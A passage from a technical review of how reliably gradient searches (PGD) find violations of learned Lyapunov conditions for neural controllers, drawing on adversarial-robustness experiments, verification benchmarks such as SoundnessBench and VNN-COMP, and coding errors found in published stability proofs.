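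A further million starts from the entire box also converged. This is a good result for the controller, but it provides no evidence for V, because if every start in the box converges, any set of states inside the box, even a random one, passes the same test.

Neither of the papers that depend on a final search describes it fully. Niloy and colleagues leave out the number of steps and the step size. Li and colleagues give no settings, so readers cannot calculate even the bound on the basin's share that their searches, which found no violations, would support.

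The wording of the claims also differs. Li and colleagues use an asterisk to mark the systems that passed "empirical PGD verification" but have no full proof. Elsewhere they list thresholds for the same systems as "verifiable", next to those with complete proofs. They are more precise in their conclusion, where they write that for six variables they can formally verify only that trajectories stay inside a set. Niloy and colleagues call both of their checks an "evaluation" and conclude that the simulations give "strong empirical support". A reader is less likely to mistake this for a proof, although it omits the violations that the search found.

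### Search as a final check or as a training aid

The main argument for accepting a search that finds no violations as the final check is that the alternative is often worse. For the large region of the planar quadrotor, 58 hours of computation produced a proof for a band of almost no thickness. Anyone who wants to use that region must therefore rely on search or simulation, and in the first-stage models, simulation missed flaws in V that PGD found. Li and colleagues take this position and say they must rely more on empirical checks as the number of variables grows.

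A search also needs only values and gradients, so it works for conditions that verifiers don't accept, for large networks, and for functions whose bounds are loose. The search and the proof gave the same result in all 35 cases where all runs were reported and a proof was feasible.

Yang and colleagues use search only to guide training, and a verifier must confirm the result. A missed violation therefore wastes time but can't lead to a false claim. Their results and those of Shi and colleagues also weaken the argument that search is the only option for larger systems. Both groups obtained complete proofs for six and eight variables by choosing a simple V, a small controller and a modest region, and Shi and colleagues also trained the networks to suit the verifier. The lack of a proof for a large quadrotor region is therefore partly due to design choices.

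Whether a small proved region or a larger searched one is more useful depends on where the machine will start. If it will only ever start near its resting point, the small proved region is clearly better, and a search that finds no violations in a region seven times as wide adds little. If it must recover from states far outside the proved region, the proof doesn't cover those states, while a search at least tests them. A paper can combine the two, with a proof for an inner set and a search for the rest, provided it states the boundary between them.

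The strongest argument for trusting the search in the outer region is its agreement with proof, but that agreement comes from systems with two and four variables, where random restarts cover the region best and a proof is available anyway. For six variables or more, where a search would be most useful, these papers report either searches that found no violations but lack complete proofs, or complete proofs without the number of models that failed.

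## Experiments on restarts, steps and the choice of search

Li and colleagues' method did not reliably produce a valid V for the largest system they tried, a quadrotor that flies in three dimensions. The quadrotor has twelve state variables (three each for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation), and its controller sets the thrust of four rotors. The first stage of training consistently produced a working controller. The second stage alternates between PGD and retraining, and even after prolonged retraining, PGD with longer runs and more restarts often still found violations.

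The second stage took longer on larger systems. It averaged between 1.6 and 3.8 minutes on the two-variable tasks, 53 minutes on the cartpole and about three hours on the six-variable systems. The paper gives no time for the twelve-variable quadrotor. The stage ends early if the search finds no violations for long enough, and otherwise stops after a fixed number of rounds. The longer times are therefore probably due partly to the extra work of removing violations, although each round may also take longer on a larger system.

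The paper gives no settings for the successful searches, so readers can't tell how much stronger they were. In the README of *Two Stage Neural Controller Training*, the example of the final check turns the attack on with a single flag and gives no numbers. The counts would have been useful because, if k of N restarts end at a violation, k/N estimates the share of starting states in the basin, and hence how many restarts the training search would have needed.

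### A million trajectories without a failure

Li and colleagues also simulated over a million trajectories of the twelve-variable quadrotor from inside the sublevel set, and every one converged. By the rule of three, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 3 in a million starting states fail to converge, if future starts follow the same distribution. A failing region with such a small share of the volume could still be wide, because in twelve dimensions a cube with 3 millionths of the volume of a larger cube has sides 35 per cent as long.

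The simulations and the violations are compatible, because a trajectory through a violating state may still converge, as it does for the balanced pendulum with its energy function. Some trajectories may fail, but from fewer than 3 in a million starting states.

The two results may come from different networks. The paper reports a training time for this quadrotor only for the first stage, and according to the README, the released models for it never went through the second. If the simulations used such models, the pattern is the same as on the cartpole and the planar quadrotor, where first-stage models passed every simulation but failed every PGD search.

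Simulating from the violating states would help to separate these explanations. If all of those trajectories converge, the search has found flaws in V but none in the controller. If any fails to converge, PGD has found a real failure that a million random starts missed. Li and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Stronger attacks on image classifiers

The most systematic experiments on search settings come from image classification and are now several years old. Researchers use PGD to look for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that a classifier mislabels. Each pixel may change by at most a fixed amount, so the allowed changes form a box around the image, and PGD searches that box for changes that increase the classifier's loss. The classifier's adversarial accuracy is the share of test images it still labels correctly after the attack. A weak attack makes this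 number too high, just as a weak search makes a flawed V look valid.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, proposed defences that act on the logits, the scores a network computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. Clean logit pairing trains the network to give similar logits to pairs of ordinary images, and adversarial logit pairing does the same for an image and its attacked version. A related method, logit squeezing, penalizes large logits. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing need no attack during training, so they add little computation.

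In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these defences with increasingly strong searches on 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and a reduced version of ImageNet. On MNIST, where pixel values range from 0 to 255 and may change by up to 76.5, the default attack takes 40 steps of size 2.55 from one start. The second attack takes 200 steps of size 50, and the third repeats it from 10,000 starts. On CIFAR-10, the three attacks take 10 steps of size 2, 400 steps of size 4, and the same 400 steps from 100 starts.

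The table gives adversarial accuracy for some of their models. "Adversarial training" here means training entirely on attacked images. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the minimum share of images on which the strongest attack succeeded, out of those on which the default search found no adversarial example.

| Images | Defence | Default, one start | More and larger steps, one start | Same steps, many starts | Clean results overturned |
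|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 93% |
| Digits | Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 93% |
| Digits | Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 8% |
| Photographs | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 94% |
| Photographs | Adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% | 58% |
| Reduced ImageNet | Adversarial logit pairing, fine-tuned model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% | 89% |

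Each image is a separate search problem, like one sub-box of a state space. The same default search missed an existing adversarial example on at least 8 per cent of images for the adversarially trained digit model and at least 93 per cent for the logit-squeezing model. It succeeded on every image for an undefended digit classifier. The search's reliability therefore depended on the network, and a success rate measured on one network does not transfer to another.

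The adversarially trained models are the closest parallel to counterexample-guided training, because Mosbach and colleagues trained them against the default attack. On the digits, that attack made the model fail on 48 images in 1,000. The second attack raised that number to 73 and the third to 120. A search with the training settings therefore missed at least 60 per cent of the failures a stronger search could find.

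### Steps compared with restarts

For logit squeezing on the digits, taking more and larger steps defeated 45 per cent of the images that had survived the default attack, using five times the computation. Using 10,000 starts then defeated 87 per cent of the remaining images and multiplied the computation by another 10,000. For the adversarially trained models, the steps produced most of the attack's gain on the photographs, while restarts contributed more on the digits, so adjusting one setting cannot replace adjusting the other.

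The table does not fully separate the effects, because Mosbach and colleagues changed the step size and the number of steps together and did not report many restarts with the default steps. They did measure accuracy over a grid of step sizes and step numbers, and found the default poorly chosen for the digits. Steps of 50 are almost two-thirds of the largest allowed change, presumably long enough to jump over minor peaks in the loss. In the one-dimensional Lyapunov example, long steps jumped over the violation instead. The best step size depends on whether the search needs to skip small peaks or find them, which is a reason to try several sizes.

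Restarts matter most when a few search problems are much harder than the rest. One run of the second attack succeeded on 61 per cent of the images under logit squeezing. If each run had that chance of success on every image, ten runs would almost certainly succeed on all 1,000, yet 10,000 runs failed on 50. These 50 may have no adversarial example, or only ones with very small basins of attraction.

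Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD 10,000 times on single images and plotted the losses it reached. With ten classes, a loss of at least −ln 0.1, or 2.3, guarantees an adversarial example, because the correct class then has a probability of at most 0.1 and some other class is at least as probable. For some images, PGD reached a loss that high only from a good starting point. The average success rate of single runs is therefore a poor guide to how many restarts the hardest cases need.

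### Masked gradients

Logit squeezing and clean logit pairing made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around an image along two random directions and found that it can have many local maxima, where gradient ascent stops. This effect, called masked or obfuscated gradients, was common among defences of that period. According to Mosbach and colleagues, work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner and by Uesato and colleagues had already broken most of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference.

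Adversarial logit pairing was more robust than the other two methods on digits and photographs, with accuracies up to a few points above plain adversarial training under the strongest attack. Mosbach and colleagues do not determine whether this small gain reflects real robustness or a distorted loss surface. PGD alone cannot distinguish between them, because either would make the attack fail.

Counterexample-guided training of a Lyapunov function could have the same side effect. It lowers the violation at the states PGD reaches. This can happen because the networks satisfy the decrease condition there, or because local maxima form that keep PGD away from the remaining violations. Longer searches found violations in the twelve-variable quadrotor, which fits this explanation but also fits the simpler one that the basins of attraction around those violations were always small.

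Gradients can also become uninformative because of the form of V. Li and colleagues write V as a sigmoid of a network's output N, which keeps V between 0 and 1. By the chain rule,

∇V·f = V(1 − V) ∇N·f.

The factor V(1 − V) is 0.25 where V is 0.5, but 0.0099 where V is 0.99, which is close to the upper threshold in several of their systems. Other things being equal, a gradient step there is about 25 times shorter, and small counterexamples tend to survive training near the thresholds. A search could avoid the shorter steps by climbing ∇N·f instead of V(1 − V)∇N·f. Since V(1 − V) is positive, the two expressions have the same sign everywhere and so the same violations. This change needs no extra computation, whereas compensating for the shorter steps could take 25 times as many.

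### Choosing where to start

A better starting distribution can also replace many restarts. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) draws 70 per cent of its starting states uniformly. It places the other 30 per cent near the surface of a small ball that the proof excludes around the equilibrium, because the solver is most likely to fail there.

Their controller for the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, shows how much this can help. The region is a cube with sides of length 2, and the excluded ball has a radius of 0.1. A layer 0.01 thick around the ball fills 0.017 per cent of the cube, so about 17,000 uniform starts are needed for a 95 per cent chance that at least one falls in it. If the 30 per cent of starts that are concentrated fall within that layer, nine starts are enough for the same chance. The gain applies only to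 violations near the ball, and finding any others still depends on the remaining uniform starts.

When a system's region of attraction fills little of the box, the main problem is finding starting points inside it. In the first stage of training, Li and colleagues use gradient steps to move some random points to where V is below the upper threshold, and others to where V is close to 1. When they replaced this with uniform sampling, the cartpole and planar quadrotor models failed simulation, search and proof in every run, even with both stages of training. A final search could use the same method to make all its restarts useful. However, the points that move inwards stop just inside the threshold, so the search would still need other starts deeper in the set.

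### Searches that need no gradient

Hu and colleagues describe two alternatives to PGD for finding violations. One is a generative network, which learns to turn random numbers directly into candidate violations. Such networks usually train against a second network that judges their output, but here the size of the violation replaces the second network. The other is particle swarm optimization, which moves many trial states through the region at once. At each step, a state's velocity combines its previous velocity, a pull towards the worst violation it has found, and a pull towards the worst that any state has found. The method needs only values of the objective, so it still works where gradients vanish.

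All three examples in the paper use PGD with 60 steps of size 0.04. One of them, an iron sphere held in the air by an electromagnet, also uses a swarm of 1,000 particles for 60 steps. None uses the generative network. After training, the solver dReal proved the Lyapunov conditions outside the excluded ball for all three systems, which have two or three variables. These searches were therefore good enough for training, but the paper does not compare the three methods to find which works best.

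A more useful statistic would be the number of times dReal reported a violation after the heuristic search had found none, but Hu and colleagues do not give it. The training procedure produces this number, because it calls dReal only after the search finds no violation and returns to training if dReal reports one. Apart from any spurious violations that dReal reported, the number would show how often the search missed a violation.

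Their printed objective may also put PGD at a disadvantage. It adds the amounts by which a state violates two conditions, that V be large enough and that it fall fast enough, counting zero for any condition that holds. Like the formula Yang and colleagues print, it is therefore flat wherever both conditions hold. If the code uses it, PGD is no better at finding violations than random sampling, and the generative network has no training signal until it happens to produce one. A swarm can keep moving when all its values are equal, so it still tests new states. The required margin helps all three methods because more states violate the stricter conditions.

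Mosbach and colleagues also tested SPSA, which estimates gradients from values of the loss at randomly perturbed images. In their test on digits, it used a batch of 8,192 for each of 200 steps, which requires at least 1.6 million evaluations of the loss per image. Logit squeezing kept an accuracy of 54.1 per cent under SPSA, compared with 70.6 under default PGD and 39.0 under one run of PGD with better steps. PGD with 10,000 restarts computed 2 million gradients per image and lowered the accuracy to 5.0 per cent. With computation of that order, many starts with exact gradients did far better than one start with carefully estimated gradients.

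Such methods suit state spaces better than images, because estimating a gradient by changing one variable at a time takes 13 evaluations for a system with twelve variables but 785 for a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit. Havens and colleagues use finite differences of this general kind in their PGD tests of controllers that steer by camera images. Each image is 84 by 84 pixels, but they search over the machine's starting state, which has far fewer variables.

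### What carries over to state spaces

The image experiments give good reason to distrust a search run with only one combination of settings, especially the one used in training. The same applies to problems with few variables, where PGD can also take poor steps, use too few starts or follow a misleading gradient, as the one-dimensional example showed.

Restarts may not help as much with controllers as they do with image classifiers. Ten thousand starts cover almost none of a 784-dimensional box, so restarts help there only because the basins are wide. In two dimensions, as with a pendulum, the same number of starts can form a 100 by 100 grid, which tests the region directly even if the gradient is useless. A masked gradient is therefore a much smaller danger for a pendulum than for an image classifier. The twelve-variable quadrotor is closer to the image case, since a grid of 10,000 points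 would have barely more than two points along each side.

Violations may also be rarer in a trained Lyapunov function than adversarial examples are in a classifier. A single default run found an adversarial example for every image on the undefended digit classifier, whereas after long training V may have only a few small violations near its thresholds. The experiments on weakly defended classifiers therefore show how a search can miss adversarial examples that are common, and the results for adversarially trained models are probably a better guide to searching for Lyapunov violations.

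A Lyapunov proof also has to meet a stricter standard than a classifier. The 10,000 restarts lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained digit model by less than five percentage points, which matters little to someone comparing classifiers. If the 1,000 images were 1,000 parts of a state space, a failure in any one of them would invalidate the certificate.

### Searching with increasing budgets

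A paper that relies on PGD could show how its result changes with the search budget. The researchers would fix the networks, run new searches with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million restarts, and report the worst value found each time. They would also repeat the series with more steps and with several step sizes, because extra restarts do not correct a step that is too long. If the objective is flat, the number of steps does not affect whether the search finds a violation, so a stable result across step counts would be uninformative.

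The worst value of ∇V·f is a poor quantity to report because ∇V·f approaches zero near the equilibrium even for a valid V. Almost every search would therefore return a small negative number from the inner edge of the band. Dividing by V removes most of this effect. In the one-dimensional example without the bump, ∇V·f/V is −2 everywhere. With the bump, it rises to 0.25 at the violation and stays near −2 elsewhere, so a value above −2 indicates that V falls more slowly than usual.

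If the worst ratio keeps rising as the budget grows, the search has not yet found the worst state, and a larger budget may reveal a violation even if every search so far has found none. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, searches at increasing budgets would have shown the budget at which violations began to appear. If the ratio stays the same across several step sizes and tenfold increases in restarts, and many restarts reach the same state, the search has probably found the worst state among those with sizeable basins of attraction.

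A stable result adds less when there are more variables. Suppose again that the region and the basin are balls. Going from 60,000 to 600,000 clean restarts lowers the largest plausible basin radius from 0.7 to 0.2 per cent of the region's radius in two dimensions, but only from 44 to 36 per cent in twelve. Halving that radius in twelve dimensions would take about 4,000 times as many restarts.

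## Tests of gradient search where the right answer is known

Running PGD with a larger budget can show that an earlier search missed a violation, but even the largest search may have missed some. To count every miss, researchers need to know the right answer from another source. They have planted violations in networks, solved the search problem exactly, and used systems whose region of attraction has a known formula.

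### Planted violations

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained small classifiers to contain counterexamples that PGD rarely finds. They wanted to test verifiers, since a verifier that certifies such a network as correct must have a bug, but the same networks can also be used to test PGD.

Each input consists of 10, 25 or 75 numbers. The classifier should give the same label throughout each box, which extends 0.2 or 0.5 in every direction from a random input. In half the boxes, Zhou and colleagues pick a random point near a corner and assign it a wrong label. Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The first reaches zero once the network gives the chosen point its wrong label by a small margin. The second is the ordinary adversarial training loss, using PGD in every box.

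The two losses conflict because the second tends to remove the violation that the first creates. Zhou and colleagues cap the margin at 0.01, since a larger margin makes the planted point easier to find. They also keep training on the points PGD found in the last 300 rounds, because training only on the newest points often undid earlier corrections.

All 260 planted points, ten in each of 26 networks, were real counterexamples. After training, the box containing each point was attacked with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The PGD search used over 200 times as many gradient steps per box as the largest search during training. The attacks found a counterexample in 54 of the boxes and none in the other 206, or 79 per cent.

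Most of the 206 basins that the search missed must each cover less than 0.3 per cent of the starting points. By the rule of three, 1,000 restarts miss a basin of that size only about one time in twenty, so if all 260 basins had been at least that large, the search would have missed about 13 or fewer.

The violations are also narrow. In one network with 25 inputs, the planted points were on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point, in a box with sides of length 1. A cube that extends 0.00026 in each direction fills about 10⁻⁸² of the box. In two dimensions, a square of the same width fills about one part in 3.7 million, so a grid of 3.7 million points would be certain to hit it. The Van der Pol command uses more evaluations than that, 18 million. In six dimensions, the grid would need 5 × 10¹⁹ points. A grid can therefore rule out violations this narrow for a pendulum, but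 they are a serious concern for a quadrotor.

Branch and bound did little better within the time limit of 100 seconds per box. α,β-CROWN refuted about 10 of the 206 boxes when it split on the states of hidden units and about 7 when it split the box itself, based on the percentages Zhou and colleagues report.

These results prove that a network can pass a very strong search and still contain a violation. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because Zhou and colleagues designed their method to produce such networks. The boxes without planted points can't show this either, because some may contain violations that nobody planted. The attacks found no counterexample in any of those 260 boxes, but α,β-CROWN proved only 45 per cent of the boxes free of counterexamples for the simplest convolutional networks, and 17.5 per cent for those with three convolutional layers.

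Counterexample-guided training of a Lyapunov function resembles the second loss and has no term that preserves a violation, but the dynamics can still make one unavoidable. If a bounded sublevel set of V contains a starting state from which the machine never reaches the equilibrium, V must violate the decrease condition somewhere in that set. Training V against PGD can then move or narrow the violation but can't remove it. In that case, a violation hidden from PGD would reflect a real failure of the controller.

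SoundnessBench is now part of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verification. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench instance that year had a counterexample, so a tool's miss rate is the share of instances it failed to refute.

A second benchmark includes both networks known to have a violation and networks known to have none. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks that encode logical formulas with 2 to 100 true-or-false variables. Fifty of the formulas have a solution and fifty have none. A violation exists only at a corner of the input box, where every input is exactly 0 or 1, and only if those values solve the formula.

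Uniform random sampling would never hit such a corner, but PGD can, because projection sets any coordinate that overshoots to exactly 0 or 1. PGD still has to find the right corner among as many as 2¹⁰⁰. By contrast, the violations of a Lyapunov condition usually have some volume, because if V rises at a state and its rate of change is continuous there, V also rises at all sufficiently close states.

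### Exact answers for image classifiers

Exact solvers can measure how often PGD misses violations in networks where none were planted. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) used the type of solver that Dai and colleagues later applied to Lyapunov conditions. The solver computes the exact error, which is the share of test images that have an adversarial example, counting images the classifier already gets wrong. PGD's error is the share for which PGD finds one.

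PGD's error cannot exceed the exact error, and the difference between them is the share of images on which PGD missed an adversarial example. A small difference can still mean a high miss rate. If the exact error were 5 per cent and PGD's error 4 per cent, PGD would have missed a fifth of the vulnerable images.

For larger classifiers, verifiers leave some images undecided, so we know only a range for the exact error. Ladner and colleagues include results for six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per classifier. The table divides the images that each classifier labels correctly when unaltered into verified, refuted and undecided. We calculated the refuted share as the remainder, assuming that the verifier timed out only on correctly classified images. The last column shows the miss rate if every undecided image had an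 adversarial example.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.0% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.3% | 10.8% | 14.3% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.5% | 20.4% | 1.3% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.6% | 21.8% | 1.3% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 18% |
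| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.4% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 30% |

These limits apply to α,β-CROWN's whole search for counterexamples, including branch and bound. PGD alone may have missed more, because branch and bound may have found some of the counterexamples. For the two classifiers with the largest allowed change, the full verifier missed at most 6 per cent of the vulnerable images. For the wide CIFAR-10 network with the smaller change, it could have missed anywhere from zero to 57 per cent.

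The figures don't transfer directly to Lyapunov functions. Each image has its own small box with thousands of inputs, whereas a Lyapunov search covers one large region with a few variables. The classifiers' training is also closest to that of the controllers of Shi and colleagues, who train on guaranteed bounds, so the figures are less informative about controllers trained only against PGD.

### Trajectory searches and known regions of attraction

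Havens and colleagues tested their trajectory search on control systems with known regions of attraction. If the largest ball in which PGD finds no failing starting state extends beyond the true region, either the search missed a failing state or the fixed-time test wrongly accepted one.

Their largest example has up to 1,000 variables and follows

dx/dt = −(1 − xᵀMx) x,

where M is a matrix that makes xᵀMx positive for every x other than zero. Where xᵀMx is below 1, the state moves towards the origin, and where it is above 1, the state moves away. The region of attraction is therefore the ellipsoid xᵀMx < 1. The largest ball inside it has a radius r* equal to the ellipsoid's shortest half-axis.

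Havens and colleagues compared their estimated radius with r* for ten random matrices at each of seven sizes from 2 to 500 variables, and for one matrix with 1,000. The estimates tended to be slightly too large, by a similar amount at every size. The largest case took less than four hours on a laptop, even though each finite-difference gradient required 1,001 simulated trajectories. Sum-of-squares programming, an established method of proof, is difficult to apply to this system beyond 10 variables.

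Havens and colleagues attribute the overestimates to their choice of tolerance for the final distance. The exact solution of the equation suggests another cause. Every trajectory follows a straight line through the origin, and with q = x(0)ᵀMx(0), its squared distance from the origin is

‖x(t)‖² = ‖x(0)‖² e⁻²ᵗ / (1 − q(1 − e⁻²ᵗ)).

If q is above 1, the denominator reaches zero and the state goes to infinity in finite time. A ball with a radius 1 per cent larger than r* contains a start with q = 1.02, from which the state goes to infinity after about 2 units of time. The simulations last 10 units, so this start fails under any tolerance, and a search that found the true maximum would reject the ball. The overestimates therefore probably mean that PGD stopped before reaching the worst direction, although numerical details, such as how finely the program adjusts the radius, could also contribute.

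The formula also explains why the errors stayed small. Among starts at the same distance from the origin, the final distance depends only on q and increases with it until the state diverges. On a sphere, the only local maxima of q are at the ends of the ellipsoid's shortest axis (or axes, if several are equally short). Almost every restart would therefore reach a worst start if it ran long enough. Progress is slow when the ellipsoid has several short axes of nearly equal length, but stopping between them causes only a small error in the radius.

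This result shows that PGD can handle 1,000 variables when nearly every start leads to the worst state, but not how it performs when a violation has a small basin, as in the networks with planted violations.

Havens and colleagues also tested neural controllers. For a pendulum with two state variables, the PGD estimates were several times larger than a region Yin and colleagues had proved with a different method. Havens and colleagues judged the estimates a reasonable match to the true region. For a cartpole, they estimated balls of radius 0.18 for a controller that receives the state and 0.28 for one that receives camera images. They compared both balls with the true regions on a two-dimensional slice of the four-dimensional state space, and the estimates included some states from which the cartpole fails.

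The paper gives two possible reasons for the cartpole errors. PGD may have stopped at a local maximum, or checking the state after a fixed time may be too poor a test of true convergence. The second is plausible because the test accepts a squared final distance of up to 0.1, or a distance of about 0.32, which is larger than either estimated radius. A trajectory could therefore end farther from the equilibrium than it started and still pass. The errors can't be counted as PGD misses without a stricter tolerance.

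Even a precise miss rate from these experiments would apply to failing trajectories, not to violations of the decrease condition.

### Lyapunov conditions in the verification competition

VNN-COMP's LSNC-ReLU benchmark covers the decrease condition. It uses a controller and V for a planar quadrotor with six state variables, trained with the method of Shi and colleagues. A small ReLU network approximates the quadrotor's dynamics. In each of the 80 instances, the verifier must decide whether the Lyapunov condition holds in a random band c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The time limits add up to 0.6 hours, an average of about 27 seconds per instance.

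The 80 instances all concern the same network, so they are far from independent tests. A violation at a state where V is 0.5 makes the condition false in every band that contains 0.5, so a search that misses it could fail on many instances. The share of false instances also depends on how the organizers draw the thresholds. A miss rate on this benchmark would therefore measure how well PGD works on different parts of one V, but not how often it fails across controllers.

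The competition awards 10 points for a proof and 10 for a valid counterexample, whether the counterexample comes from PGD or from branch and bound. Scores therefore don't measure how many violations PGD missed. One entrant, SuperSimple, runs PGD first and then computes bounds without splitting the problem. The bounds can only prove a condition, so all of SuperSimple's refutations come from PGD. It took part in every benchmark, including LSNC-ReLU. Among the Lyapunov instances that at least one tool refuted, the share that SuperSimple did not refute is a lower bound on its miss rate, because there may be violations that no tool found.

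This comparison would not work for every benchmark, because some were filtered using PGD. For a benchmark of transformer-based image classifiers, the α,β-CROWN team removed the instances in which PGD found a counterexample with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps. Any violation left in that benchmark is one PGD already missed, so the measured miss rate would be close to 100 per cent however rare such violations are. In a CIFAR-100 benchmark, the team kept some instances with adversarial examples, which make up about 18 per cent of the total.

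The competition's cersyve benchmark covers related conditions for safety certificates, which guarantee that a system never enters a forbidden set. It has 12 networks with two to six state variables, some of them fine-tuned. The networks differ more than the LSNC-ReLU instances do, but 12 are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely. Safety certificates also do not require V to decrease towards an equilibrium.

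### Rejected Lyapunov functions with counted violations

Yarbrough and colleagues provide the closest test on Lyapunov functions. They took ten candidates that their verifier had rejected during training, one early and one late candidate for each of five problems. The verifier checks every linear region of V, so it could count the regions with a violation. They measured how long α,β-CROWN took to find its first counterexample when it ran PGD before computing any bounds.

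| Problem | State variables | Early candidate: violating regions | Time to first counterexample | Late candidate: violating regions | Time to first counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system, smaller box | 2 | 5 | 1.8 s | 2 | 2.0 s |
| Polynomial system, larger box | 2 | 7 | 2.3 s | 1 | 7.1 s |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 7 | 1.8 s | 2 | 2.1 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 221 | 2.0 s | 1 | 47.3 s |
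| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | 545 | 2.6 s | 1 | 3,159.7 s |

α,β-CROWN refuted all five early candidates within three seconds, probably with PGD. For the late robot arm, it took 53 minutes to find a violation in the one region that had any. PGD runs first and normally takes a small part of that time, so it almost certainly missed this violation and left branch and bound to find it. PGD may also have missed the violations in the late Lorenz candidate and the late polynomial candidate on the larger box. Yarbrough and colleagues don't report PGD's result separately, so PGD probably missed between one and three of the ten.

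Only the three slowest candidates have a single violating region. The five late candidates are more relevant to a final check because training had already removed most of their violations. PGD missed at least one of them and perhaps three, but five cases are too few to estimate a general rate.

Violations may have been harder for PGD to find because V is piecewise linear. ∇V jumps at the boundary between linear regions, so the gradient of ∇V·f in one region gives no information about a violation in a neighbouring region. The verifier of Yarbrough and colleagues avoids this problem by starting a local optimizer at the centre of every region before it computes bounds. It found the robot arm's violation in 13 seconds, either with that optimizer or with the bounds. PGD might miss fewer violations with a smooth V, whose gradient has no such jumps.

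The training method may have made the task easier. Yarbrough and colleagues trained against counterexamples from a complete verifier, whereas training only against PGD tends to leave the violations that PGD can't find.

None of these studies measures how often PGD misses violations in a representative set of learned Lyapunov controllers. The ten candidates come from only five problems. Three of those problems have no controller, and none has more than four state variables. A representative test would also need smooth Lyapunov functions, systems with six or more state variables, and candidates that had already passed a PGD search.

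## Errors and gaps that remain after a formal proof

A verifier can prove that a condition holds for every state in a region, but someone has to specify the right condition and region. The proof also applies to a mathematical model, and the real machine may behave differently. A fair comparison with gradient search has to include these weaknesses, several of which occur in published controllers.

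### A proof that skipped 47 per cent of its region

*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) trains controllers for four systems. The largest is PVTOL, a six-variable model of an aircraft that takes off vertically and moves in two dimensions. The paper reports a provably stable controller for PVTOL in every run, after 13 hours on average, and claims that no automated method had achieved this before. The training loop uses PGD to find most counterexamples and accepts the networks only when a mixed-integer solver finds none.

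The solver was meant to skip only the states whose six coordinates were all below 0.1 in magnitude. Because of the coding error that Yang and colleagues discovered, it skipped every state with at least one such coordinate, which is 47 per cent of the box. It probably skipped a much larger share of the reported region of attraction, which had an average volume of only 0.011 in a box of volume 64. If a region of that volume was roughly a cube centred on the equilibrium, it extended 0.24 in each direction, and the solver checked about 4 per cent of it. Almost any trajectory that converges must also cross the wrongly skipped states, because otherwise all its coordinates would have to fall below 0.1 in the same time step.

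Yang and colleagues found the error in code released by 10 December 2023, seven months after the paper appeared, and reproduced the published results with that code. The 29 December version uses the correct region, but they could not complete training with it. The error means that the published proof did not establish the paper's claim, although the original controllers may still have been stable and V may have had no violations among the skipped states.

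A second verifier did not reveal the mistake. Yang and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on models trained with the original code and gave it the same faulty region to compare the times fairly. It finished in 217 seconds, compared with 1,935 for the original solver, but both programs proved the same incomplete claim. Counting how many random states the rule excludes would have been a better test. Of 1,000 random states in the box, the faulty rule excludes about 470, while the intended rule would almost certainly exclude none.

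Shi and colleagues later showed that the original goal was achievable. They trained a controller for the same aircraft in an hour, and α,β-CROWN completed the proof after examining 41 million boxes. The proved region has over 4,000 times the volume that Wu and colleagues reported.

### Targets that are not equilibria

Lyapunov's theorem assumes that the machine stays at the target once it is there, so the controller must output exactly the input that holds it in place. Li and colleagues tested the controllers that Wang and Fazlyab released with *Actor-Critic Physics-Informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (2024), and none met this requirement. For a mass pushed along a line, the output at the target was 0.3733 instead of zero, so a mass at rest there would accelerate away. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the output was −0.0633, which should also have been zero.

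Li and colleagues found a related error in Chang and colleagues' code, whose controller always outputs zero at the target. That is correct for the pendulum but not for a vehicle on a curved path, which has to keep steering to stay on it.

If the target is not an equilibrium, a smooth V with its minimum there must have violations arbitrarily close to it, because motion away from the target raises V. A verifier can still miss them if they all lie in the set it excludes. For example, if the target is zero, dx/dt = 0.05 − x and V = x², then V changes at the rate 2x(0.05 − x), which is positive between 0 and 0.05. A check that excludes all states within 0.1 of zero finds no violation, yet every trajectory converges to 0.05. A PGD search with the same exclusion would also find none, but evaluating the velocity at zero immediately shows that zero is not an equilibrium.

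The controller's formula can remove this problem. Yang and colleagues use

u(x) = clamp(φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*),

where φ is the network, x* is the target and "clamp" limits the result to what the motors can deliver. At x* the two network terms cancel and leave u*. Dai and colleagues had already built this property into their controller in 2021, and Li and colleagues use a version with a smooth limit.

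### What a proof guarantees near the equilibrium

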